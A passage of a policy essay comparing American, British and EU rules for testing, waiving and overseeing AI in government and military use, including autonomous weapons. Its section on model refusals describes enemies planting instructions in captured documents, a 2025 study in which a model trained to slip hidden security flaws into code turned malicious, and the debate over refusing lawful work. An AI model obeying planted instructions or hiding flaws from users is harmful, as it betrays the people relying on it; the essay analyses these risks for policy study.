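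NSPM-11 has no such tier. Its policy rests on four pillars: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. The first two concern getting commercial models into use quickly. Assurance comes closest to safety, a word that the White House did not use anywhere in the memorandum. Every AI system must instead have four properties, whatever its purpose:

- Reliability: it performs as required, without failure, under given conditions.
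- Robustness: it keeps up its performance in varied circumstances, including ones its designers did not intend.
- Steerability: people can shape its internal behaviour to pursue a given set of objectives.
- Controllability: people can monitor what it does and correct it.

These are good engineering standards, and clearer than much of what they replaced. Controllability and steerability address loss of control, which few defence papers do. But all four standards describe a relation between a system and its user, so software that accurately tracked peaceful protesters could meet them. The accountability pillar is the obstacle to such use. It bars agencies from using AI for unlawful surveillance, for censorship or to "embed ideological bias", and makes commanders answer for compliance. Foreign civilians appear only in the statement of purpose, where the White House expects AI to spare them by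 making operations more precise. The 2024 framework had also treated harm to them as a risk to control.

The memorandum adds a protection that Biden's lacked: no company may have the power to disable or degrade a system that the forces depend on, or to change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. For a soldier, this is plainly a safety rule. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) justified replacing NSM-25 partly in those terms, saying that the older memorandum had fostered dependence on single vendors and burdened adoption with "ideological mandates". The complaint about vendors does not fit the text of NSM-25, which called for rules that would give the government "access to a wide range of AI systems" and keep the market competitive, though dependence may have grown in practice.

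Readers of NSPM-11 disagree about how much it changed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to rights. Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon under Biden, sees more continuity than change. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, he points out that NSPM-11 and the earlier memorandum both make human commanders responsible for how their forces use AI, and adds that the real doubt is whether this administration will respect the checks on it. His co-writer Vinh Nguyen, formerly responsible for AI at the National Security Agency, thinks the White House requires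 both speed and safeguards.

Horowitz is right about accountability, and NSPM-11's requirements for technical quality are no weaker than NSM-25's. But outsiders affected by the systems are now protected by general duties instead of specific bans. The new policy on national security systems that Trump ordered could restore some of those bans, as could the classified annex, but nobody outside government could check the annex.

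### Britain's principles since the defence review

Britain has changed its tone more than its rules. In its June 2022 Defence AI Strategy, the UK Ministry of Defence called it imperative not to cede a vital advantage to adversaries and promised to pursue that advantage while "upholding the standards, values and norms of the society we serve". A companion policy paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, set out five principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability.

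Reliability, understanding and responsibility resemble the American principles, but human-centricity goes further. The ministry committed to considering the effects of its AI on everyone involved, explicitly including civilians and the targets of military action. It added that there could be a strong ethical case for using a system that did more good than harm, so holding back is not automatically the safe choice. Hegseth's sentence about speed addresses the same worry, but he settled the question in advance for all systems, whereas the ministry asks officials to weigh each one.

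The Strategic Defence Review of 2025 made AI central to British defence plans without withdrawing the principles. To apply them, the ministry has appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer in each of its major organisations to oversee compliance under Joint Service Publication 936, according to UK Defence Journal's *MoD publishes report on responsible military AI*. The officers' first joint report, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), measures how mature the department's own procedures are and leaves out the "wider impacts of AI adoption". When the ministry presented the report, it cited the review's hope that AI would make the armed forces "stronger and safer", where "safer" refers to the forces themselves.

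By June 2026, the UK Ministry of Defence was emphasising the risk of falling behind. In *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), the defence secretary, the chief of the defence staff and three other senior leaders told all ministry staff that Britain must "adopt and exploit AI faster than our adversaries" or lose its operational advantage. They mentioned responsible and ethical use but did not name the five principles. They promised a new Defence Strategic Approach to AI and said the ministry would develop a legal and ethical framework, which suggests they considered the existing one incomplete.

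The prime minister launched a rapid delivery taskforce at the same time. According to the UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*, the unit has exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls but must still work within "strict policies and assurance processes". The ministry will also set up an advisory group that includes ethics experts. The announcement does not specify which procedural controls the taskforce may skip, but the principles still bind it unless those controls include parts of JSP 936.

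### A model that refuses

Developers of commercial models train them to refuse requests that could lead to serious harm, and often add filters that block dangerous questions and answers, because they cannot tell who is asking. For example, a question about how a nerve agent would spread through an underground station might come from a terrorist, and a civilian safety tester would want the model to refuse it. The same question might equally come from an army chemical defence specialist who is planning an evacuation. The specialist would regard a refusal as a malfunction, and the model would not meet NSPM-11's definition of a reliable system as one that performs "as required".

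The military case against refusals is strong on a closed network. The army has already vetted the users, so the main reason for suspicion is gone. Much of what a commercial model learns to avoid, such as weapons, targeting and breaking into computers, is lawful work for the armed forces. Refusals are also hard to predict, because a small change of wording can trigger one, and staff cannot plan around an unpredictable tool. A refusal can even lead to civilian deaths if an officer is trying to work out whether a blast would reach a school. Finally, commanders, unlike a company's training staff, answer to courts and elected ministers for their decisions.

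Defenders of refusals point out that military networks are not perfectly closed. An insider can misuse a model, and a spy can steal it, which is most dangerous if the model never refuses. An enemy can also plant instructions in a captured radio log or an intercepted document, and a model that obeys whatever it reads will follow them. The Pentagon's own chief technology officer, Emil Michael, has called the weaponisation of models concerning and holds companies responsible for safeguarding them against exploitation, according to Stassis (2026), in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*. Defenders also argue on legal grounds that soldiers must refuse manifestly unlawful orders, so replacing them with software that never refuses removes a check on the commander. However, a model usually has too little information about a situation to judge whether an order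 is lawful.

Much depends on whether a developer can remove refusals for legitimate work without making the model worse in other ways. In an experiment published in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to slip security flaws into code without telling the user, and it began to give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. When the training examples showed users asking for flawed code for a security class, the effect disappeared. A stated legitimate purpose therefore seems to matter, although weapons work might turn out differently.

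Companies already build separate versions. In June 2025 Anthropic announced models for national security customers that it said refused less often when handling classified material. Such a version meets the specialist's need without loosening the public one. It also shows the limits of the "any lawful use" clause, which overrides a vendor's written policy but does not change what the model learned in training. A model can therefore still refuse a request that the contract allows.

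Civilian and military ideas of safety also conflict over updates after delivery. When a developer finds a way around its safeguards, civilian practice favours fixing every copy at once. Under NSPM-11, the government must first know about and approve any material change to a military copy. This keeps a unit's software from changing unexpectedly just before an operation, but it also leaves the flaw open for longer.

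A sensible requirement would distinguish two kinds of refusal. A military model should resist instructions from anyone outside the chain of command, and here the civilian and military meanings of safety agree. Whether it should ever resist its own commander is a question of authority that better engineering won't settle. Nguyen writes that it remains undecided whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress sets the limits on military use generally.

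## Testing before use

A language model has to be tested on the work it will do, because a buyer cannot tell from a contract whether it will refuse a legitimate request, invent a document or misread a map. Safety institutes test some frontier models for general dangers, but the organisation that uses a system for a particular job, or the company that sells it for that purpose, is responsible for checking it. Because civilian and military rules are based on different ideas of safety, civilian tests mainly cover harm to the public, while military tests mainly cover failure against an enemy.

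### Civilian agencies and manufacturers

The US budget office's memorandum M-25-21 requires agencies to follow seven minimum practices for high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before deployment, the agency tests the system under conditions that reflect its real use and writes a plan for reducing the risks. If the vendor will not share its code or training data, the agency can send the system queries and study the answers.

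The agency then writes an impact assessment covering the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its costs, and its effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the remaining risk. The other five practices mostly apply while the system is in use. They are monitoring, operator training, human oversight, appeals, and feedback from users and the public.

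M-25-21 sets no pass mark, so an agency that finds errors in one case out of twelve can go ahead if the official accepts that rate. Small pilots can also start without the full set of practices, provided the agency's chief AI officer certifies and tracks them. The agency therefore judges its own AI systems, and the main outside check is that other people can read what it publishes.

In the EU, the manufacturer does most of the work. Before selling a high-risk system, it must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the AI Act's requirements. It sets up a quality management system, tests the AI system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance, and compiles the technical documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark, and in most cases registers the system in an EU database.

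For most sensitive uses, including decisions on public benefits, the company assesses its own system. An outside body must examine some biometric systems, and products such as medical devices that already need outside approval. A public body that buys a high-risk system must also assess its effect on fundamental rights before first use. These duties start in December 2027 at the earliest, so there is no record yet of how well they work.

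### Verification, validation and two kinds of trial

Military test and evaluation has older roots and its own vocabulary. Suppose an army wants software that spots armoured vehicles in drone video.

1. Verification is checking that the software meets its written specification. If the specification calls for finding nine vehicles in ten from a certain height, testers measure that on footage the software has never processed.
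2. Validation is checking that the software meets the user's need. A specification can be wrong: a system that finds nine vehicles in ten in a desert may be useless to a brigade in a snowy forest.
3. Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still building the system. They work in controlled conditions, usually with the contractor, to find faults and fix them.
4. Operational testing puts a nearly finished system in the hands of ordinary soldiers. Other soldiers play the enemy and use decoys, netting and jamming. A test organisation separate from the developers judges the result.

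Both kinds of trial include verification and validation. For major weapons programmes, US federal law bars full-scale production until initial operational testing is complete.

This sequence suits a missile better than a model that changes every few weeks. The Pentagon's operational test office therefore wrote a manual for AI, DoDM 5000.101, in 2024. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper by a US Navy officer, describes the manual's three stages: testing the model alone, testing it inside the larger system, and testing that system in operations. Government testers must use data independent of the contractor's training data, because a model can score well on examples it has already learned. After deployment, the programme must have a way to detect and respond to falling performance.

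Courtney also found two weaknesses. Each service decides for itself how much evidence is enough, so the Navy would not even have to read the Air Force's test results for engine-monitoring software before evaluating a similar tool for ships. The manual does not include deliberate attacks on the model as a formal stage of testing. Software that copes well with bad weather could still fail when an enemy feeds it doctored images.

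Weapons have stricter written rules. Section 3 of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires developmental and operational testing of all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whatever their procurement route, including a search for unanticipated behaviour. Testers must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon's algorithms on new data. After initial operational testing, they must check that later changes have not weakened critical safety features. If an update gives the weapon a new operating state, such as a new search mode, that state needs its own tests. A change in how the weapon moves between states may require another operational test of the whole system.

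The directive also sets no pass mark for tests. They must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected against an adaptive enemy, and the under secretary for research and engineering is responsible for work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. The glossary adds that minimising failures does not mean avoiding them by never engaging a target. That is reasonable, since a weapon that never fires is useless, but it leaves officials to decide how many unintended engagements are acceptable.

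Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. At the first review, the officials check that adequate test plans exist, and at the second they check the results. The main exemptions are for weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected and for supervised defences against incoming attacks on bases, ships or vehicles. Exempt weapons must still be tested.

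Britain's Joint Service Publication 936, on dependable AI, applies to AI across defence, not just in weapons, and covers a system's whole life from planning through development and testing to use. Teams must produce evidence on safety, security and performance and assess the ethical risks, and more serious risks need approval from more senior people. These rules apply to a British headquarters that adopts a tool for summarising reports, whereas Directive 3000.09 would not apply to an American one. However, the American directive is more exact about what to retest when a weapon's software changes.

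### Who can waive a test

| Requirement | Who can lift it | Grounds | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21's minimum practices | Agency's chief AI officer, in coordination with other officials | Compliance would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations | Report to the budget office within 30 days; public summary where the law allows |
| EU conformity assessment | National market surveillance authority, for a limited time | Exceptional reasons such as public security or protection of life | Notice to the Commission and other member states; no general duty to tell the public |
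| Senior reviews under Directive 3000.09 | Deputy secretary of defense | Urgent military need | No publication duty; Congress receives a list in its yearly report |
| Tests under Directive 3000.09 | Nobody, under the directive itself | None | Not applicable |
| Pentagon requirements that no statute imposes | Barrier Removal Board | None specified | No publication duty |

Some civilian exceptions are broad. In urgent cases, European police and civil protection authorities can start using a high-risk system before applying for authorisation. If authorisation is refused, they must stop using the system and discard the results. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Homeland Security adopted a policy in October 2026 that lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement, even for prohibited uses. Experts objected to the provision.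 It cannot release the department from M-25-21, which comes from the White House, but it weakens any protections the department added itself.

JSP 936 creates no public register of exceptions, so outsiders cannot compare British practice with the American summaries. Most of the Pentagon's rules do not create one either. The public can read why a civilian agency skipped an impact assessment, but when the military skips a review, at best a member of a congressional committee finds out.

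Some of this secrecy is justified, because an enemy could learn from a published waiver which weapon had undergone the least testing and perhaps what weakness to exploit. But a department could publish the number of waivers each year and the kind of requirement waived without helping an adversary much.

### The 30-day target

In January 2026, Hegseth's Department of War strategy memorandum told the Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange vendor deliveries so that the forces could have the latest models within 30 days of public release, a deadline the existing process could not meet. Hegseth made this a "primary procurement criterion", which puts a vendor that wants three months to test a military version at a disadvantage against one that does not.

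Besides Hegseth's general case for speed, there is also a safety argument for the target. Newer versions of a model often correct known faults, so an old model is not necessarily safe.

The target is hard to meet because a model needs security approval before most users see it. This approval, called an "authority to operate", is a formal decision that software is safe enough to run on a given network. Courtney puts the usual time at three to six months or longer in all three services he studied. Approval for the Army's office network does not carry over to computers in the field, which need a separate assessment.

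The Pentagon's chatbot portal, GenAI.mil, shows how practice differed from the target. The department unveiled it in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and said other companies' models would soon follow. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported that ChatGPT and Grok arrived almost nine months later, on 31 August 2026. Both were cleared for sensitive but unclassified data. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, attributed months of the wait for ChatGPT to security testing.

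Other updates may not take as long as that case, because adding a vendor also involves contracts and engineering, while a new version from an approved vendor needs less work. Courtney suggests approving GenAI.mil as a platform, so that each new model on it would not need a full authorisation. This would shorten the security check, but a new version could be secure and still summarise intelligence worse than the old one.

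Hegseth's memorandum also calls for measures of deployment speed, cycle time, usage, mission impact and "model objectivity", but not error rate. A project leader who delays a tool because it invents grid references may therefore have only a poor speed score to show for it.

### What the Barrier Removal Board has done

The same memorandum created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly under the under secretary for research and engineering and can waive requirements not set by statute. The memorandum's wording on testing is ambiguous. Hegseth wanted to eliminate "blockers to" a list of things including data sharing, network authorisations, and test and evaluation. Literally, this means removing obstacles to testing, perhaps by building more test ranges. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which implies that testing is itself an obstacle.

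Hegseth's speech on the subject has the same ambiguity. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him promising that "we are blowing up these barriers", after a list that again included test and evaluation. He called the board a "barrier removal SWAT team" and said it could take delays to the deputy secretary.

The board appears to have published no list of its waivers, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has ever waived a test. The best public assessment is Kane and Chaudhry (2026), *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, a commentary on the site War on the Rocks. They credit the board with starting a necessary effort that removed long-standing barriers, but they criticize the department for not building the staff and facilities to evaluate what it then adopted. Courtney makes the related point that the board handles obstacles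 one at a time after they arise and provides no standing route for approving models.

Results are also hard to find. Hegseth gave the seven leading AI projects six months to hold their first demonstrations. The projects include GenAI.mil and a scheme for AI agents in battle planning. Kane and Chaudhry report that the department missed the July deadline and said nothing about the projects' status. The department may have held demonstrations in secret, but it has not claimed any.

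The limits of the board's power are unclear. It cannot waive the law that requires operational testing of major weapons, but Directive 3000.09 is not a statute. Under the directive, only the deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews, and there is no procedure for waiving the tests. Yet the board's power over "non-statutory requirements", as worded, would cover both. The secretary outranks his deputy and could have meant the newer memorandum to prevail. If the board has waived the reviews or tests, it has in effect changed the directive without rewriting it.

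The board's place in the organisation raises another difficulty. Under Directive 3000.09, the under secretary for research and engineering oversees the standards for developmental testing. The Department of War's *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage* (2026), a companion memorandum signed on the same day, confirms that the centre responsible for test resources is also part of the under secretary's organisation. It also makes the under secretary chair of a new group for clearing "bureaucratic blockers". One person is therefore responsible for fast adoption, test standards and waivers. This can speed up sensible decisions, since the person who understands a test also knows when it is redundant. However, it also means that testers' objections go to the person whose deadline they threaten.

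Other parts of the department have been adding checks. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes an instruction that took effect in September 2026. Military organisations must set risk requirements for each use of AI, verify before deployment that the AI performs well enough, and monitor it afterwards. Developers must treat code written by AI as unverified, and a person must approve any AI-made change to a function critical to safety or security. These requirements are close to the civilian practices in M-25-21 but do not include appeals or published summaries. They are not statutory, so the board could presumably waive them.

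Courtney explains that in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, Congress required the department to have a team to assess AI models and a department-wide framework with testing procedures and performance standards. But the framework is not due until June 2027, about a year and a half after the 30-day target began.

### The test office after the 2025 cut

The director of operational test and evaluation is the official most independent of these deadlines. Congress created the post in 1983 because it doubted that the services would report failures in their own weapons. The director approves the operational test plans of major programmes and reports to the secretary and Congress.

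In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46, with 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive. He argued that much of its work duplicated work done elsewhere or went beyond what the law required, and he expected to save more than $300 million a year. The cut left fewer people who can tell a service that its test was too easy, but it did not cancel the tests, most of which are run by the services' own operational test organisations.

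The office lost half its staff only five months after it published its AI manual. Directive 3000.09 also requires it, among other duties, to set standards for realistic testing, for retesting after changes, and for collecting data once a weapon is in use. The remaining staff must do this work while the department takes on more suppliers. In May 2026 the department raised the number of AI companies cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, and Kane and Chaudhry found no matching growth in its capacity to evaluate their products.

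Newer orders bypass the office. In NSPM-11, the White House ordered standard test methods from the National Security Agency and the director of national intelligence. These were due in early October 2026, and none appear to be public. Kane and Chaudhry overlook this assignment when they criticise NSPM-11 for naming no office responsible for assurance. They also attribute the one-month deadline to NSPM-11, but its public text says only "without delay", and the 30 days come from Hegseth's memorandum. They are right that NSPM-11 directed no money to the work. Even a planned AI test range depends on Congress providing funds.

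The next change may come in Directive 3000.09, which Trump ordered the department to update. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how the department would limit the risks if a new version shortened testing. If the revision gives the office fewer duties, its staff will be better able to handle the work, but fewer people outside the programmes will check the weapons.

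Government auditors have criticised the department's guidance more than particular tests. According to Courtney, the GAO concluded in 2023 that the department had no department-wide guidance on buying AI and no guidance on monitoring results, for example through AI-specific performance indicators. The department agreed with the GAO's recommendation but had not carried it out by the time of the audit. The auditors' October 2026 findings on Responsible AI are similar. Two programmes could therefore buy similar software, test it to different standards and both follow the rules, though this does not prove that any fielded system is unsafe.

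Weak testing has worse consequences when a system is used at speed. Kane and Chaudhry write that American forces used Claude within the Maven targeting system to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. If one suggestion in a hundred had been wrong, officers would have had to catch about ten mistakes that day. Testing can measure the model's error rate, but only operational testing can measure how often tired officers notice its errors.

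### One model at two desks

Suppose two American organisations want to use the same newly released language model. A benefits agency would use it to read claims and recommend whether to pay them. A military headquarters would use it on a classified network to summarise intelligence reports and draft plans. The table shows what the published rules require each to do.

| Step | Benefits agency | Military headquarters | Time |
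|---|---|---|---|
| Decide which rules apply | High-impact AI under M-25-21 | National security system, so M-25-21 does not apply; not a weapon, so neither does Directive 3000.09 | No fixed limit for either |
| Clear the software for the network | Authorising official signs an authority to operate | Authorising official signs; a separate approval may be necessary for field computers | No fixed limit for the agency; usually three to six months for the military |
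| Test the model on the task | Past claims with known outcomes, plus a plan to reduce risks | Benchmarks chosen for the use, verified before deployment | No fixed limit for the agency; military target of 30 days from public release, including all other steps |
| Assess effects on people | Impact assessment, independent review, signed acceptance of risk | No equivalent in the published rules | No fixed limit for the agency |
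| Try it with real users | Optional pilot; feedback from staff and the public | Exercise with staff officers; formal operational test only if the programme falls under the test office's oversight | No fixed limit for the agency; within the 30 days for the headquarters |
| Waive a step | Chief AI officer, with a public summary where the law allows | Barrier Removal Board, with no duty to publish | Board meets monthly |
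| After deployment | Monitoring, human oversight, appeals | Monitoring against benchmarks | Continuous |

The headquarters has less time than the agency to test the model, and its test may be harder. The agency can check the model against thousands of past claims, many already corrected on appeal. Nobody has verified answers for an unfinished war. Intelligence officers disagree about the same report, which an enemy may have planted. The staff could test the model on old operations with known outcomes, but its training data may include accounts of the famous ones.

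The agency must test more broadly than the headquarters. It has to find out whether the model rejects more valid claims from people who write poor English, because a wrong refusal can leave someone unable to pay their rent. No published rule requires the headquarters to check whether the model mislabels civilians more often in one dialect than another, though its own standards for intelligence analysis might lead it to do so, and a careful commander would want to know.

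When the company releases its next version, the agency can keep the old one until it has tested the replacement. The headquarters is supposed to have the new version within 30 days, so its testers may have barely finished with one version before they must start on the next. It could keep both versions running and use the new one for real work only after it has matched the old one on a fixed set of tasks. Hegseth's target allows this if "deployed" can mean available to a test group.

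Courtney proposes a more formal solution that ties certification time to risk. A chatbot for office work would get an automated check within 72 hours. Tools that support a mission, such as the headquarters' summariser, would get a 15-day review that builds on another service's tests. Targeting and weapons software would go through the full process. The first two reviews would fit within the 30 days, and the time saved on harmless tools could go to testing dangerous ones.

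A general-purpose model is hard to keep in one category because people can use it for other tasks. An officer using one to summarise a report can also ask it which of the buildings in the report to strike first, and certification does not prevent this. The department would have to limit what each installation can do, or monitor its use and move it to a stricter category when that use changes.

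## Human control over the use of force

Tests can measure how often a targeting system is wrong, but they cannot determine who should decide to fire. Governments use similar phrases for the human role in decisions involving AI. The EU's AI Act requires "human oversight" of certain civilian systems. The US Department of Defense calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", the British Ministry of Defence for "context-appropriate human involvement", and many states at the United Nations for "meaningful human control". The phrases differ in what a person must be able to do and in whether deciding before launch is enough.

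### Four standards

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, disregard or reverse its results, and stop it safely. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. In most cases nobody has to approve each result. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watch list, where two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can lift this rule for police and border forces.

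The American standard requires "appropriate" judgment by commanders and operators. It applies only to weapons and doesn't specify how much judgment is appropriate. Just Security cites a 2016 statement in which the US mission to the UN called the term deliberately vague because the right level changes with the environment. Choosing the weapon, area and time of an attack can all count as judgment, so a commander may have exercised enough of it before launch.

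Britain has described human control over weapons in several ways. The Cove quotes "appropriate human oversight" from Joint Service Publication 936, and "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement" from the 2022 policy paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* accepts two forms of involvement, supervising a weapon in real time or setting the limits within which it operates, and rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets with neither. The Department of Defense has not ruled out such weapons, but the British ban is narrow because it doesn't cover weapons whose limits people set in advance.

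Campaigners brought "meaningful human control" into the UN debate in 2013, but states have never agreed on a definition. The International Committee of the Red Cross offered one of the more concrete versions of the idea in 2021. It recommended banning unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricting the rest by type of target, duration, area and scale, with a person able to intervene in time.

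| Standard | Who | Must be able to do what | When | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight (EU) | Trained staff of the organisation using a high-risk civilian system | Understand, disregard, override and stop it | During use | Law, from December 2027 at the earliest; does not cover military use |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment (US) | Commanders and operators | Exercise judgment over the use of force, to a degree that varies | No fixed moment | Internal order |
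| Context-appropriate human involvement (UK) | No fixed person | Supervise the weapon or set its operating limits | Before launch or during the attack | Policy |
| Meaningful human control (UN debate) | Usually commanders and operators | Foresee and limit the weapon's effects; in many versions, also intervene | Throughout the weapon's life, in recent proposals | No agreed text |

Suppose an army wants to send a drone with no radio link over a valley for an hour to attack any tank it recognises. American rules would allow this if senior officials had approved that type of weapon for that kind of mission. The British ministry could accept it if the commander's choice of valley, hour and target counted as enough human involvement. Supporters of meaningful human control would probably disagree with one another, with some accepting these limits and others objecting that nobody could call the drone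 back. Article 14 of the EU AI Act would not apply to the army's drone, but a high-risk civilian system that nobody could stop would have difficulty meeting its requirements.

### Three kinds of weapon

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sorts weapons into three categories by who selects the target, and one category is a subset of another.

- A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected. The operator picks a ship, and the missile steers itself to it.
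- An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, can select and attack targets without further human action.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is an autonomous weapon that an operator can interrupt before it does unacceptable damage. The Phalanx gun, which shoots down missiles approaching a warship while the crew watches, is the usual example.

The software in a semi-autonomous weapon can find and track possible targets, show them to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected and determine when to fire. The operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, instead of a single vehicle. A type of tank does not count as a specific target group, so the drone over the valley is autonomous.

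It is unclear how precisely an operator must define the target group. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones hunt down single tanks that might have belonged to the formation, it is doubtful that a person selected those targets. The answer matters because semi-autonomous weapons need no senior review.

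The category also depends more on intended use than on technical ability. A weapon with a planned autonomous mode needs the review even if crews normally operate it semi-autonomously, but a weapon whose software could select targets does not need it if nobody intends to use it that way. Just Security describes the resulting disputes over the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone that Libyan government forces used against retreating rivals. A 2021 UN report described it attacking without a data link, and some analysts called it fully autonomous. The manufacturer, STM, disputes that and says a human operator carries out its strikes.

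### What senior officials approve

The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review a new autonomous weapon before formal development. At the second review, before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research. Besides the testing checks, the officials must verify that the design allows appropriate human judgment in the weapon's planned use. The weapon must keep its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or request operator input. The plan for its use must account for the risk to people and things that are not targets, and lawyers must review it.

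At the second review, the officials want a demonstration that the controls, training and tactics allow such judgment. Approval covers a type of weapon and its use. A substantial change in the weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures requires a new review.

Supervised defences against incoming attacks are exempt from the review only if they fire at objects and not at people. Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against objects, such as jammers, are also exempt. Congress has legislated on notification when the deputy secretary waives the review, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

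The Pentagon no longer discusses particular weapons, so it is unclear how often officials have used the review. In 2019 the Pentagon said that no weapon had yet needed it, Breaking Defense reported.

The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, so an attack program that picks its own next computer needs no approval under it. It also excludes unarmed platforms, even fully autonomous ones. An unarmed drone could find a vehicle by itself and pass the position to software that recommends a strike, and the directive would apply only to the missile that someone then fired. That missile would be semi-autonomous if an operator had selected the target. The directive does not specify what the operator must look at or for how long, leaving that to training and other orders.

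### Why the directive requires no approval of each strike

Officials often describe American policy as keeping a human "in the loop", meaning that a person approves each attack. A Defense Department official told NOTUS in June 2026 that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop". The phrase is not in the directive. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, had already corrected the same error about the 2012 version. The official may have been describing practice, but a Phalanx gun in automatic mode fires without anyone approving the shot.

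*Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an article on the Lieber Institute's law-of-war site at West Point, describes the American standard as requiring that commanders and operators can intervene and override when necessary. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires this only for operator-supervised weapons. Other autonomous weapons must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and must break off an attack that goes beyond its limits, but they need not stay in contact with anyone. When the Pentagon reissued the directive, Michael Horowitz said it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

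Requiring human approval for every use of force has practical drawbacks. A crew may have only seconds to stop a salvo of missiles. Jamming can cut the radio link to a drone, and if the drone then had to abort, an enemy could stop it by jamming. American diplomats also argue that last-minute approval is not always the best-informed decision, because a commander who spent a day studying a target may know more than an operator with a grainy picture.

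Critics argue that the word "appropriate" gives too much discretion to the department that wants the weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) credited the Pentagon with taking the subject seriously but judged the directive an "inadequate response" to the legal and ethical risks. The Lieber Institute article is more favorable to the American approach but warns that a flexible standard could become a formality under pressure. It recommends minimum review procedures, more explainable systems, and tighter control over the riskiest functions.

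Those proposals would fix the standard's main flaw, which is that it has no measurable test a commander could fail. Requiring a person to approve each shot would be easier to enforce but would make missile defence unworkable. Requiring a minimum amount of review for planned attacks on buildings would avoid that problem, because there is usually time for it.

### The overdue revision

The updated directive that the White House ordered in NSPM-11 was due on 3 September 2026 but is still not public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what changed, if anything, and the published assessments are about Trump's order or the existing directive.

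Trump's order could either weaken or strengthen human control over weapons. Under its adoption pillar, agencies must remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and officials could easily describe the senior review as one. But under its assurance pillar, every AI system must be controllable, so that people can correct what it does. Applied literally to weapons, this requirement is stricter than the 2023 directive, because nobody can correct a drone that has lost its communications link. The instruction for the update mentions the chain of command and operational authorities, but not human judgment over force.

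Besides testing, Gallego's June letter to Hegseth covered the danger a rushed revision would pose to American troops and alliances. An incident with a badly tested weapon could kill American soldiers or civilians in a host country, and that country might then close its bases or airspace. An enemy could provoke such an incident by deceiving the weapon. Gallego asked whether the department had assessed that possibility and whether it briefs allies when autonomous weapons cross their territory. Later that month, NOTUS reported that he had received no reply.

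Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 update, was less worried. He told NOTUS that the current version was written to adapt to new technology and that he trusts the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons. Commanders have strong reasons to avoid a weapon that might hit their own troops, but they have less incentive to avoid errors that kill only foreign civilians, which most concern the directive's critics.

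Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argued that Hegseth had already "apparently removed" the human-judgment requirement in his January AI memorandum. That is probably wrong, because five months later the president ordered an update to the directive, and a defence official cited it as current policy. The memorandum may still have weakened the requirement in practice by making speed the priority, but that is harder to prove.

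Just Security recommends clearer definitions rather than an overhaul, starting with how narrowly an operator must define a target group. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes a larger change, which is to treat the software that links sensors, analysts and launchers as a weapon system in its own right and so bring it under rules like those for missiles. It also notes that the directive now has a fixed revision cycle for the first time, because Trump ordered an annual review. Annual reviews can keep the directive up to date with technology, but they also give officials a yearly chance to loosen it.

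### Who starts an attack

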